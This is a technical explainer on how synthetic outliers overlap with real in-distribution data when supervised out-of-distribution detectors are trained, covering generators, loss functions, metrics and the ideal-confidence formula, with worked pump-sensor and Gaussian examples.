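# Label conflicts between real in-distribution data and synthetic outliers in supervised detectors

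## What is a label conflict in a detector trained on synthetic outliers?

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags inputs unlike another model's training data, so that people don't rely on that model's output for them. Detectors are needed because a trained model produces an output for every input, even when its training gives no basis for one. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an automated diagnosis system that encounters a new disease and classifies it, with high confidence, as one of the diseases it knows. A model that predicts a number has the same weakness, and its error on such an input has no upper limit.

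In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the model's training examples, and the model is meant to work on them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from outside it. Real OOD examples are mostly unavailable when a detector is trained. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) give three reasons in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*: such cases are rare, some are very expensive to produce (for example, by damaging an industrial machine), and they vary so much that the few on record seldom represent the rest.

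One way to avoid this is to fit the detector to ID data alone. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the mean of the training data, relative to the data's spread in each direction. An autoencoder compresses an input and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Detectors like these need no outliers, but each assumes something about the shape of the data. In the paper *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on small pictures that one can check by eye. The Mahalanobis distance worked very well when the data lay along a line but failed when they lay along a wavy circle, which no single normal distribution fits.

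The alternative is to create the missing class artificially. A synthetic outlier is an artificial input that is labelled OOD and stands in for real OOD inputs during training. A supervised detector learns from examples of both labels to tell the two apart. The idea predates deep learning. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) recast the search for regions of low data density as a binary classification problem. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys many generators built for the "casting task", its term for turning an unsupervised problem into a supervised one. Synthetic outliers are also called "pseudo" or "artificial" outliers, and sometimes "counter examples" or "negative examples".

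Ruff and colleagues point out that several detectors fitted to ID data alone implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole input space. The builder of a supervised detector also assumes a distribution for anomalies, but then draws training samples from it. Wherever that assumption is wrong, the error enters training as a labelled example.

### The two training losses

The simpler supervised form is a binary classifier. Write c(x) for the detector's confidence, its estimate from 0 to 1 that the input x is ID. Let p(x) be the density of ID data, q(x) the density of synthetic outliers, and r the number of synthetic outliers per ID sample. Training minimises

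L = E over p of [−ln c(x)] + r · E over q of [−ln(1 − c(x))]

where E stands for an average. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.11 on an ID sample and 2.30 on a synthetic outlier, so the classifier learns to give high values to the first and low values to the second. The ratio r is a free choice, and Steinbuss and Böhm find it surprising how many inventors of generators leave it undiscussed, since it helps to determine which inputs the detector rejects.

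The classifier can be part of a larger network. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (2022) generates outliers as points in the space of the network's internal features and applies the same binary loss to a score computed from the network's class outputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) starts from this method. *AP-OOD* (2026) applies the loss to text, with a confidence of exp(−d²), where d is a learned distance.

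The second form is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Here the starting point is an ordinary classifier with K classes, whose output f(x) is a list of K probabilities. Training rewards it for being right on ID data and for being noncommittal on outliers:

L = E over ID pairs (x, y) of [−ln f_y(x)] + λ · E over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k ln f_k(x)]

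The second term is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30, and the term rises to 4.15 when the classifier assigns 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. At test time, the largest class probability is the ID score. This score ranges from 1/K to 1, so it can rank inputs but does not estimate the probability that an input is ID.

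A common variant adds an extra class for outliers to the classifier. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant disease images, compares this variant with outlier exposure and treats it as a rough upper bound on what a detector can achieve when the OOD distribution is known in advance. The choice of method may matter less than the variety suggests. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary discriminator, outlier exposure and an extra class in the same way on standard image sets, the methods performed similarly. All of them also assume that the outliers are labeled correctly.

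### Overlap and conflict

A pump has two sensors, one for motor speed and one for current, both rescaled to run from 0 to 10. In normal operation the current stays within one unit of the speed, so ID readings fill a diagonal band that covers 19% of the square of possible readings. An engineer who has 1,000 normal readings and no recorded faults draws 1,000 synthetic outliers at random from the whole square. About 190 of them land in the band. Roughly one in six training points in the band is therefore labeled OOD, even though its two values don't distinguish it from a normal reading.

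The band is an overlap, a region where both ID data and synthetic outliers have positive density. A label conflict is the contradictory training signal in this region, where similar inputs carry the labels ID and OOD. If a real reading and a synthetic outlier have the same values, their combined binary loss is −ln c − ln(1 − c), where c is the detector's confidence that the input is ID. No value of c makes both terms small. The loss is lowest, at 1.39, when c is 0.5, which leaves the detector undecided about a normal reading. Under outlier exposure, the same pair trains the classifier both to predict the correct class and to favour no class, so the conflict can harm the model's main task as well as its detector.

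The expression comes from Krumbiegel and colleagues, who describe conflicts between real ID and synthetic OOD samples that blur the decision boundary. They also give the limiting case in which every possible input is ID. A generator would still produce samples labeled as outliers, and all of those labels would be wrong.

In practice, a label conflict matters where ID data are common enough, relative to the outliers, for the conflict to affect real inputs. Taken literally, the definition of overlap covers almost everything. For example, about 95% of a normal distribution's probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, but its density is above zero everywhere, so even an outlier ten standard deviations out is technically in an overlap.

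Label conflicts can also arise without a generator. Outlier exposure usually draws its outliers from large collections of real images or text, which may well contain ID material. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from their web photographs every image that also appeared in the ID datasets, but removing exact duplicates leaves other pictures of the same kinds of object. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark built on the assumption that ID samples are mixed into the auxiliary set.

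### Easy, near and conflicting outliers

In the pump example, a synthetic outlier at speed 9 and current 1 is far from the band and easy to reject. One at speed 5 and current 6.3 lies just outside the band, so it is a correctly labelled near-boundary outlier. One at speed 5 and current 5.4 lies inside the band, so its outlier label conflicts with the real data.

Easy outliers do little to determine where the boundary lies. Suppose the engineer keeps only outliers at least four units from the diagonal. Boundaries at two units and at 3.5 units then separate the training data equally well, but only the first would detect a slipping belt that puts the current 2.5 units off its normal value. People want correctly labelled outliers close to the band because they narrow the range where the boundary can lie.

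Some experiments support this. Hendrycks and colleagues found that preprocessing text outliers to resemble the ID text improved detection significantly. They suggest that without this step, the network may rely on superficial cues to identify the outliers. However, "near" has to mean near in the features that the network uses. When the same team used images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. Those outliers were easy to identify even though their content was close to the ID data. The team also tried giving difficult outliers more weight, which helped with the hardest anomalies but slightly hurt the detection of plain noise, so a training set probably needs some easy outliers as well.

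Useful synthetic outliers lie close to ones that conflict with the real data. In the example, a point at current 5.9 is in conflict and a point at current 6.1 is not, but we know this only because we specified where the band ends. Real data come with no such boundary. One of the toy problems in *phepy* has two groups of training points on a line with a gap between them. Its reference solution counts the gap as ID because a model may be able to interpolate there, while a detector based on local density treats the two groups as separate. A synthetic outlier in the gap is mislabelled under the first view but useful under the second, and we cannot tell from the data alone which view is right.

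Karzanov and Detyniecki aim for outliers that are neither trivially easy nor impossible to distinguish from in-distribution data. They place them where a strangeness score falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of held-out real calibration data. This is a sensible compromise, but by construction about 4% of the calibration samples score in the same range.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of one procedure producing both kinds. The team used an image generator to replace ordinary objects in street photographs with unusual ones, for example a car with a penguin. A penguin in the car's place, against the same road, is a good near-boundary outlier. Sometimes the generator produced another car instead, which was then labelled OOD while thousands of real cars were labelled as cars.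 Checking that the region contained an object did not catch the mistake, because a car is also an object. The team found 1,307 such cars using a second detector that recognises objects by name. Restoring the original images and labels raised average precision for cars, a standard score for object detection, from 51.0% to 54.7%, though this is one class in one experiment.

### How to score a detector

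Suppose the engineer later obtains 1,000 ID readings and 1,000 real faults for testing. The detector gives each reading a confidence, where 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that the reading is ID.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input receives a higher ID score than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. If two ID readings score 0.9 and 0.6 and two OOD faults score 0.7 and 0.2, the ID reading scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning scores at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

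FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. If 200 of the 1,000 faults pass at the threshold that passes 950 normal readings, FPR95 is 20%. Some papers, including those by Hendrycks and colleagues, instead treat OOD as the class to be detected, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. Their FPR95 therefore can't be compared with figures that use the first definition, although their AUROC can be compared with other papers'. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they found that outlier exposure cut FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% and raised AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%.

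Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, here 950 out of 1,150, or 83%. It depends on how common faults are. If the test had 100 faults instead of 1,000 and the detector still accepted a fifth of them, precision would be 98%.

A detector is well calibrated when its confidence matches the observed share of ID inputs at that confidence. Of 100 inputs with a confidence of about 0.8, about 80 should be ID. If all 100 are, the detector is underconfident.

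AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the detector ranks inputs, and Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves both unchanged. A label conflict can therefore lower a detector's confidence on normal data without affecting either metric. In the pump's band, there are about 1,000 ID training labels to 190 OOD labels, so a detector that reproduces that ratio gives normal readings a confidence of 0.84. If all real faults fall outside the band and score near zero, its AUROC is 1 and its FPR95 is 0%, even though every reading at 0.84 is normal.

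## Why do synthetic outliers land on in-distribution data?

Let A be the region of inputs that really are ID. The share of synthetic outliers with a wrong label is the probability that a draw from the generator's distribution q falls in A. For the pump, it was 19%, the share of the square that the band covers. Other generators use other distributions, but nearly all of them start from ID data. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, describes the task as producing diverse and representative outliers from ID data alone. Outliers made this way tend to fall near the ID data, and some fall in A.

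### Uniform sampling

The most common generator in the survey by Steinbuss and Böhm draws points uniformly from a box that encloses the real data. The box often runs from the smallest to the largest recorded value of each feature, and some researchers widen it by 10% or 20%. The procedure doesn't exclude the region where in-distribution data lie, so synthetic outliers can land there.

Suppose the ID data fill half the range of each of d independent features. A then takes up 0.5^d of the box, which is 25% with two features and about 0.1% with ten. The table shows the effect on 10,000 outliers. The last column counts near misses, outliers outside A that would fall inside if it were 10% wider in every feature.

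| Features | Outliers in A | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 525 |
| 5 | 313 | 191 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With ten features and 10,000 real samples, about ten of the 10,010 training labels in A are wrong, which hardly matters. But near misses also become rare. Only 16 are left to mark where A ends in all ten dimensions, and with 20 features there are usually none. The boundary can then lie almost anywhere between the real data and the distant outliers. Getting back to 525 near misses with ten features would take about 337,000 outliers, and roughly 330 of those would fall in A.

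Having many features doesn't by itself prevent mislabelling. If ID values fill 90% of each range, 35% of the outliers still land in A with ten independent features. If the pump had eight more sensors that could show any value in normal operation, the ID region would still cover 19% of the ten-dimensional box. Mislabelled outliers become rare only when the data leave much of each range empty or when the features constrain one another.

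When features do constrain one another, A can become so thin that uniform outliers provide no information about it. The haystack problem in *phepy* is an extreme case. Its ID inputs have nine features that vary jointly and one that is constant. The phepy package's code counts an input as ID only if the constant feature equals exactly −0.42. A therefore has no thickness in that direction, so a point drawn uniformly from a box with any width there has zero probability of landing on it.

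A detector trained on uniform outliers failed on this problem anyway. In the first version of the *phepy* paper, Tyree, Rupp and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 0.547, barely above chance, compared with 0.973 and 0.964 on their two-dimensional problems. The detector's precision was 0.01, no better than if it had given every input the same confidence, because about 1% of the test inputs are ID.

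The paper attributes the failure to overlap between ID inputs and outliers. Because the ID inputs lie in a slice of zero volume, the outliers could literally overlap with them only if the box they were sampled from was also flat along the constant feature. It may have been, because the sampling method that the paper cites draws from the range of values in each training batch, and a constant feature's range has zero width. Every outlier would then also have the value −0.42, so no training example would show the feature at a wrong value, and widening the box by a percentage of its width would change nothing. If the box did have some width, the classifier may have been too smooth to separate such a thin slice from the outliers on either side of it.

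Several papers in the survey draw each feature from its own recorded values instead. For the pump, this means combining the speed from one reading with the current from another. If the real readings fill the band evenly, about 20% of these combinations fall inside it. If speed and current were unrelated, the combinations would follow the same distribution as the real readings, so all of them would be mislabelled.

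### Moving real inputs

Many generators start from a real input and move it. Steinbuss and Böhm describe a method with a noise setting between 0 and 1. At 0, each outlier is an exact copy of a real input with the opposite label, and at 1 the outliers spread uniformly over the whole range. They cite earlier experiments suggesting that 0.1 is a good value, particularly with many features. For the pump, that setting moves a reading at speed 5 and current 5 by at most half a unit in each variable. Speed and current then still differ by at most one unit, so every outlier made from this reading stays in the band.

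Outliers leave the band with a smaller step if they move away from its centre line than if they move in a random direction. Suppose the readings are spread evenly across the band's width and the engineer changes only the current, by a fixed amount. If each step is up or down at random, 75% of the outliers stay in the band after a step of 0.5 units, and 25% stay after a step of 1.5 units. If every step leads away from the centre line, half stay after a step of 0.5 units and none stay after a step of one unit.

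The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes such outward steps. It finds whether raising or lowering each feature would increase some measure of error, then shifts every feature by the same amount in the direction that does so. Tyree and colleagues tested it under ideal conditions, with a reference detector built from the known shape of the data. They drew new points that resembled the ID data and pushed them in the direction that raised this detector's error. A constant step gave a crisp boundary but a precision of only 0.26 on the line problem. Step lengths drawn at random between 0 and 1 raised precision to 0.81 but blurred the boundary, because the short steps left more outliers overlapping the ID data even though their directions were perfect.

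Outside such tests, the directions often come from a model that is still in training. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi adds to each image the gradient of the correct class's score, which is largest at the pixels that identify the object. A large enough step destroys the bird in a photograph and largely preserves the water behind it. Early in training, the classifier hasn't yet learned well what identifies a bird, and Regmi warns that the procedure may then fail to produce true outliers. When it fails, the photograph still shows a bird, and the loss penalises the classifier for recognising it. The step also deliberately raises the classifier's score for the correct class to make the outliers difficult, so the score can't be used to check whether the bird is gone.

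### Sampling the tail of a fitted density

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a fitted density to measure how unusual a point is. It works with a network's internal features, the numbers the network computes for each object just before its final layer. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, draws samples from it and keeps those whose likelihood is below a small cut-off as outliers. The outliers are therefore samples from a model of the ID data, and they differ from its other samples only in being less likely.

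If the fit is exact and the generator keeps only the least likely 1 in 10,000 samples, then 1 in 10,000 real ID inputs also falls in that low-likelihood region. With 50,000 training images, that is about five. If the generator supplies one outlier per image, those five share the region with 50,000 outliers, and the detector will almost certainly reject inputs like them. A tight boundary is worth losing 0.01% of ID inputs.

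Synthetic outliers overlap more with ID data when the fitted distribution is wrong. For a single feature, the least likely 1 in 10,000 values of a normal distribution lie more than 3.89 standard deviations from the mean. If the feature really follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, with the same mean and standard deviation, 41 in 10,000 ID values lie that far out. VOS also uses one covariance matrix for all classes, which assumes that every class has the same spread and shape. If one class has twice the standard deviation that the shared estimate gives it, about 5% of its members fall beyond the cut-off, some 500 times the intended share.

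Later work makes the same criticism in general terms. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the Gaussian assumption is often inadequate. Karzanov and Detyniecki add that the method depends on the network's learned feature space. If that space doesn't separate normal from abnormal inputs, synthetic outliers may overlap normal samples or fall in irrelevant regions.

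Methods that don't assume a normal distribution avoid one source of error but still rely on rarity. In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) look for the real training features farthest from their neighbours, scatter new points around them and keep the new points farthest from the data. This requires no assumption about the shape of A, but the starting points are real inputs chosen because they are isolated, and a rare but valid input can be just as isolated as one at the edge of A.

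Synthetic outliers can be placed much further from the real data. One generator in Steinbuss and Böhm's survey draws only values more than three standard deviations from the mean in every feature. With two independent, normally distributed features, 0.27% of real values fall that far out in each, and only about 7 in a million inputs do so in both. This nearly eliminates overlap, but it also removes most of the outliers' usefulness. A slipping belt, for example, gives an ordinary speed and an ordinary current that don't match, and outliers that are extreme in both variables don't resemble that fault. *ARES* (2025) also moves outward. It argues that using ID training data to imitate outliers limits their quality, and it models a region that extends away from the ID data instead of staying near the boundary.

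### Generative models trained on ID data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for samples that pass as real, and in the ideal outcome its samples follow the ID distribution exactly. To generate outliers instead, researchers change the objective. Steinbuss and Böhm describe a version that penalizes samples whose estimated ID density exceeds a threshold. Training then favors realistic samples in regions of low estimated density. Such a sample may be a good near-boundary outlier, or it may be an uncommon ID input whose density was underestimated.

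Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, use the term "mistaken OOD generation" for generated outliers that contain in-distribution content. In their example, an image labeled as an outlier shows a horse, which is one of the classifier's classes. Methods of this type usually generate many samples and keep those that seem most like outliers, such as samples from low-density areas or from early in the generator's training. Zheng and colleagues point out that this selection can also go wrong. They consider such errors common in practice and designed their method to tolerate them rather than prevent them.

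Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, offer finer control. Yoon and colleagues add noise to a real image up to a randomly chosen step, then remove it while steering the result towards a different class. In one illustration, they start from a barn and aim for an airliner. If they add too little noise, the image comes back almost identical to the original and may confuse the detector, but too much noise abruptly changes both the object and its surroundings and puts the outlier too far from the ID data. They therefore also steer away from the original class in the parts of the image that identify it. This extra steering is needed because the starting image already has the features that make it ID, and the procedure has to remove them.

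### Edits that preserve the meaning

An edited example should be labeled OOD only if the edit changes its meaning. Consider a bank's program that sorts customers' questions by topic. Replacing "cancel" with "close" in "How do I cancel my account?" changes the wording but not the question. Replacing "account" with "flight" produces a question the bank can't answer. Both edits change one word, so the number of changed words doesn't show which label is right.

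Image editors fail in a similar way. In Ilyas and colleagues' work, for example, the editor replaced a car with another car. This probably happens because image generators learn from ordinary photographs, where a car-shaped space on a road usually contains a car.

VOS samples from the tails of the ID data, so the ID inputs it mislabels are the rarest ones. A failed edit can mislabel a typical car, which puts the conflict in the middle of the ID data, where most of the detector's inputs will fall.

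### Missing knowledge and missing data

Better engineering can reduce many of these errors. Two causes remain, because the training data lack the information that would remove them.

One reason is that nobody knows the distribution of real OOD inputs. Steinbuss and Böhm observe that if we did, generating outliers would be trivial, because we could sample from that distribution. An engineer who knew which pump faults occur, and how often, would sample from those faults instead of sampling points from a square. Some of these faults might still produce normal readings, for example when a worn part doesn't yet affect the sensors. That overlap would exist in the real pump too, so the detector's uncertainty there would be correct. When the engineer invents the distribution, the uncertainty reflects the choice of generator.

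Methods have to rely on assumptions in place of this knowledge. According to Steinbuss and Böhm, outliers that rest on few assumptions cover many possible anomalies, but most of them are too easy to be useful. Assuming that anomalies lie close to the data gives more useful but less general outliers. Recent image methods use outside knowledge. Yoon and colleagues used 200 ImageNet categories as ID data and took their outlier classes from the other 800. Ilyas and colleagues used a vocabulary of 90 outlier classes, 20 of which occur in their test sets. Such a list helps keep ID classes out of the instructions, but not out of the resulting images. Regmi objects that methods relying on the knowledge in large pretrained models are less applicable to highly novel situations, where detectors are especially needed.

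People also disagree about what a generator should aim for. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two definitions of OOD data. Under one, real OOD data have a definite distribution, and synthetic outliers should match it. Under the other, which they adopt, an input is OOD if its true label is not among the model's classes. By this second definition, a bizarre picture of a horse is ID for a model with a horse class, so labeling it an outlier is wrong. VOS also defines OOD objects by class, but it selects its outliers only by rarity. Even with a perfect density estimate, it can therefore label an unusual horse an outlier, which is wrong by its own definition.

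The other cause is that the training sample is an incomplete record of A. If a region contains 1 in 1,000 ID inputs, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 independent training samples falls in it. Biased collection leaves larger gaps, which more data of the same kind won't fill. If the engineer records the pump only in summer, the data contain no cold starts, when thick oil raises the current. Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that an artificial outlier in such a gap is an outlier relative to the data but not to the true distribution of normal inputs. All the generators they survey assume that there are enough real samples for this not to matter. Krumbiegel and colleagues note that many OOD inputs are valid inputs missing from the training data.

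Generators that avoid the recorded data are especially likely to place outliers in gaps where normal readings are possible but none were recorded. One method in the survey gives outliers the highest density where a histogram of the normal data is lowest. Another spreads its points over whatever part of the space the real samples leave uncovered. The better such a method avoids recorded data, the larger the share of its remaining errors that falls in the gaps. These errors are hard to notice because no real reading nearby has the opposite label. If a pump's training data is missing cold starts, for example, a synthetic outlier placed among them creates no label conflict in the training set. The loss is low, but the detector confidently rejects the pump's first normal reading in winter.

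### When every input is in-distribution

Krumbiegel and colleagues describe a limiting case in which the whole input space is ID, so no generator can produce a correctly labelled outlier. An example would be a model that takes wind direction and hour of day as inputs, if every combination of the two can occur. A uniform sampler returns ordinary combinations, a tail sampler returns rare ones, and a perturbation turns one valid combination into another. If the real data are spread evenly and the user adds one uniform outlier per real sample, about half the labels in every part of the space are OOD, so the classifier has no pattern to learn.

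If in-distribution data fill the whole space, a generator should produce no outliers. But most generators in Steinbuss and Böhm's survey take the number of outliers as a setting, so they produce as many as the user requests even when the data leave no room for any. It is also hard to tell from the data whether there is room. A thousand samples spread evenly over the space are what one would expect if every combination is valid, but also if a few small regions are invalid and therefore empty.

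Krumbiegel and colleagues conclude that clever synthesis alone can't solve the overlap problem, which is their reason for giving less weight to outliers that conflict with ID data. The argument is strongest for tables with a few features that vary freely, where A may well fill most of the box. It is weaker for photographs, because nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is noise and a generator has plenty of room outside A. But noise outliers are too easy to teach a detector much. Useful outliers have to look like photographs, and the ID classes make up a far larger share of photographs than of pixel arrangements, so these outliers are more likely than noise to land in A.

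## What does the detector learn where the labels conflict?

Suppose some of a generator's outliers overlap with in-distribution data, and we train a classifier on both. If the classifier had unlimited data and could fit any pattern, we could calculate its confidence at every input before training.

### The ideal confidence

Consider a small region around an input x. ID samples fall there in proportion to p(x) and synthetic outliers in proportion to r q(x), so the region contributes to the binary loss in proportion to

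−p(x) ln c − r q(x) ln(1 − c)

where c is the classifier's confidence in that region. Raising c lowers the first term at a rate of p(x)/c and raises the second at a rate of r q(x)/(1 − c). The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

c(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + r q(x))

This is the share of ID samples among the training points near x. It equals 1 where there are only ID data, 0 where there are only outliers, and a value between 0 and 1 where the two overlap. In the pump's band, p is 1/19 and q is 1/100 per unit of area, so with equal numbers of readings and outliers the confidence is 0.84, as found earlier. Where both densities are zero, the formula is undefined (0/0), and the classifier's output depends on how it extrapolates.

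Confidence is 1/2 where p(x) = r q(x). A detector that accepts every input above 1/2 therefore puts its boundary where ID samples and outliers are equally dense, which may be far from the edge of A. In the pump's band, p is 5.26 times q. With 1,000 readings and 5,000 outliers, the ideal confidence in the band is 0.51, so the detector accepts all normal readings. Increasing only the number of outliers, to 6,000, lowers the ideal confidence to 0.47, and the detector rejects all normal readings.

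### How the number of outliers moves the boundary

The effect is more gradual in an example with one feature. The ID data follow a standard normal distribution, and the outliers are uniform between −5 and 5, so q is 0.1 throughout that range.

Start with one outlier per ID sample. At the centre, p is 0.399, so the ideal confidence is 0.399/(0.399 + 0.1) = 0.80. No input is more typical than this one, yet the detector is only 80% sure of it. The boundary lies where the normal density falls to 0.1:

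0.399 · exp(−x²/2) = 0.1, so x² = 2 ln(3.99) = 2.77 and x = ±1.66

A standard normal variable falls outside these limits 9.6% of the time, so the detector rejects almost one in ten ID inputs.

With ten outliers per ID sample, confidence at the centre drops to 0.399/(0.399 + 1) = 0.29. A boundary would now require a normal density of 1, but the density never exceeds 0.399, so the detector rejects everything between −5 and 5. Only about 6 in 10 million ID inputs lie outside that range. This happens even when training works correctly. Ten of every eleven training points are outliers, so a classifier that always answers "OOD" is right 91% of the time, and no other rule does better.

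| Outliers per ID sample (r) | Confidence at the centre | Boundary | ID data rejected | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | ±2.72 | 0.7% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | ±2.04 | 4.2% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.80 | ±1.66 | 9.6% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.67 | ±1.18 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.57 | ±0.75 | 45% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.29 | none | all | none |

r and q(x) enter the formula only as a product, so the width of the box matters as much as the number of outliers. Doubling the width, so that the box runs from −10 to 10, halves q and has the same effect on ID data as halving r. A weight that shrinks the loss of outliers in the overlap also acts like a smaller r there.

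This is why it is a problem that, as Steinbuss and Böhm found, inventors of generators do not discuss r. They explain that r matters because a classifier needs a prior probability that an input is an outlier, and the number of generated outliers sets that prior, intentionally or not. In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about an earlier neural detector by Sipple, which used 30 to 60 synthetic anomalies per normal sample. They note that Sipple's work gives no guidance on the proportion and tested only a small range.

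Thirty outliers per sample would be disastrous in the one-feature example, but not necessarily in other cases. With ten independent normal features and the same range in each, uniform outliers are so sparse that p is about a million times q at the centre. An ideal detector trained with r = 30 would reject only 2.2% of ID data. A generator that places outliers close to the data keeps p and q similar in any number of dimensions, so r still matters for the generators people most want to use.

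However, changing r doesn't change how inputs are ranked, because for any fixed r, the ideal confidence rises with the ratio p/q. To accept 95% of ID data, the one-feature detector must accept inputs within ±1.96, which requires a threshold of 0.37 when r is 1 and 0.055 when r is 10. With these thresholds, both detectors accept the same inputs between −5 and 5. The detector that rejected everything at a threshold of 0.5 therefore only needs a lower threshold.

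### Classification as a search for dense regions

Steinwart and colleagues turned this formula into a general result about density level sets, the regions where the density of the data exceeds a chosen level ρ. They measure density relative to a known reference distribution, so in the notation used here their density is h(x) = p(x)/q(x). They prove that a classifier trained to separate the data from reference samples, with ρ in place of r, has its ideal boundary at the edge of the region where h(x) > ρ. If the reference distribution is uniform, this region is where ID data are densest.

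Steinwart and colleagues prove that as a classifier's error approaches the lowest possible value, its accepted region approaches the true level set, and that the reverse also holds when the data have a density relative to the reference. This matters because measuring the error of an estimated level set directly requires knowing the true one, whereas classification error is easy to estimate from test samples. The proof also gave a mathematical basis to a practice that people had used as a rule of thumb.

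There is a useful way to see what the classifier is trading off. The level set is the region that maximises

(share of ID data inside) − ρ · (share of reference samples inside)

In the one-feature example with ρ = 1, accepting inputs within ±1.66 captures 90.4% of the ID data and 33.3% of the outliers, for a score of 0.571. Widening the region to ±1.96 adds 4.6% of the ID data but 5.9% of the outliers, so the score falls. With ρ = 10, every non-empty region scores below zero, so the best choice is to accept nothing, which scores zero.

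On this account, the method relies on overlap. A uniform reference covers the ID data and the space around them, and the classifier finds dense regions by comparing the density of the data with that of the reference at each point. If the reference did not overlap the ID data, the classifier would learn where the two sets separate but not which ID inputs are common and which are rare.

The boundary also need not depend on the number of reference samples. Steinwart and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by a wide margin, and weighted the classes differently in its loss. With n real samples and n′ reference samples, each real sample has a weight proportional to 1/n and each reference sample has a weight proportional to ρ/n′. In their artificial experiments, they trained on 1,000 real and 2,000 reference samples and varied ρ from 0.01 to 100.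 An engineer can therefore draw many outliers to cover the space well and still keep the effective r at 1. After the experiments, Steinwart and colleagues also doubted that values of ρ well above 1 are useful, because they produce too many alarms for events that are supposed to be rare. In the table above, for example, the detector rejects 24% of ID data at r = 2.

The guarantee covers only anomalies as Steinwart and colleagues define them, which are inputs where h is at or below ρ. The choice of reference distribution and level therefore settles what counts as an anomaly. But the pump's engineer wants to separate normal operation from faults that exist independently of any reference distribution. Steinwart and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the choice of reference and level is a guess, so a detector can find the level set almost perfectly and still do badly at finding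 faults. They also warn that their justification holds only for samples from the chosen reference and for a suitably adjusted classifier, and that other ways of sampling artificial data may lead to bad results.

### When complete overlap does no harm

If the ideal confidence is a disguised density ratio, anyone who knows r and q(x) can undo the disguise. Rearranging the formula gives

p(x) = r q(x) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

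At the centre of the one-feature example, the odds c/(1 − c) are 3.99 when r = 1 and 0.399 when r = 10. Multiplying the odds by r and by q = 0.1 recovers the density of 0.399 in both cases.

Hempstalk, Frank and Witten (2008) built a method on this equation in *One-Class Classification by Combining Density and Class Probability Estimation*. They wanted to verify that the person typing at a computer was its authorised user, with training data from that user alone. They fitted a simple density to the user's data, such as a normal distribution that treats the features as independent, and drew as many artificial samples from it as there were real ones. They then trained a set of decision trees to estimate the probability that a sample was real, and multiplied the resulting odds by the fitted density.

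The artificial samples come from an estimate of the ID density, so by design they overlap almost completely with the real data. Hempstalk and colleagues describe a perfect match between the two distributions as the ideal. The classifier then has nothing to learn, because its best output is the same constant everywhere, and the fitted density is already correct. When the fit is imperfect, the classifier learns where the fitted density is too high or too low. Hempstalk and colleagues report that combining the density estimate with the classifier can improve on either alone, on standard datasets and on the typing data. Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen (2014), in *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification*, later explored density estimates that also combine the two.

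The last step, multiplying the odds by the fitted density, is essential. Without it, outliers that closely resemble ID data can reverse the ranking, and changing the threshold won't correct it. Suppose the real data follow a standard normal distribution but the fitted one is too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Real samples then outnumber artificial ones far from the centre. With r = 1, the ideal confidence is 0.44 at 0 and 0.91 at 3, so a detector that ranks inputs by confidence puts unusual inputs above typical ones. The multiplication restores the correct order.

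Most supervised detectors omit the correction, often because q(x) is hard to calculate. An engineer can calculate it for a box or a normal distribution, but an image generator that replaces a car with a penguin gives no convenient way to calculate the probability density of the resulting photograph. Even with a known density, the method needs a classifier that estimates probabilities well. Hempstalk and colleagues point out that if a learning algorithm only minimises classification errors, too many artificial samples will make it predict the artificial class every time, as in the example with r = 10. They chose sets of decision trees because earlier work had found that these estimate probabilities well.

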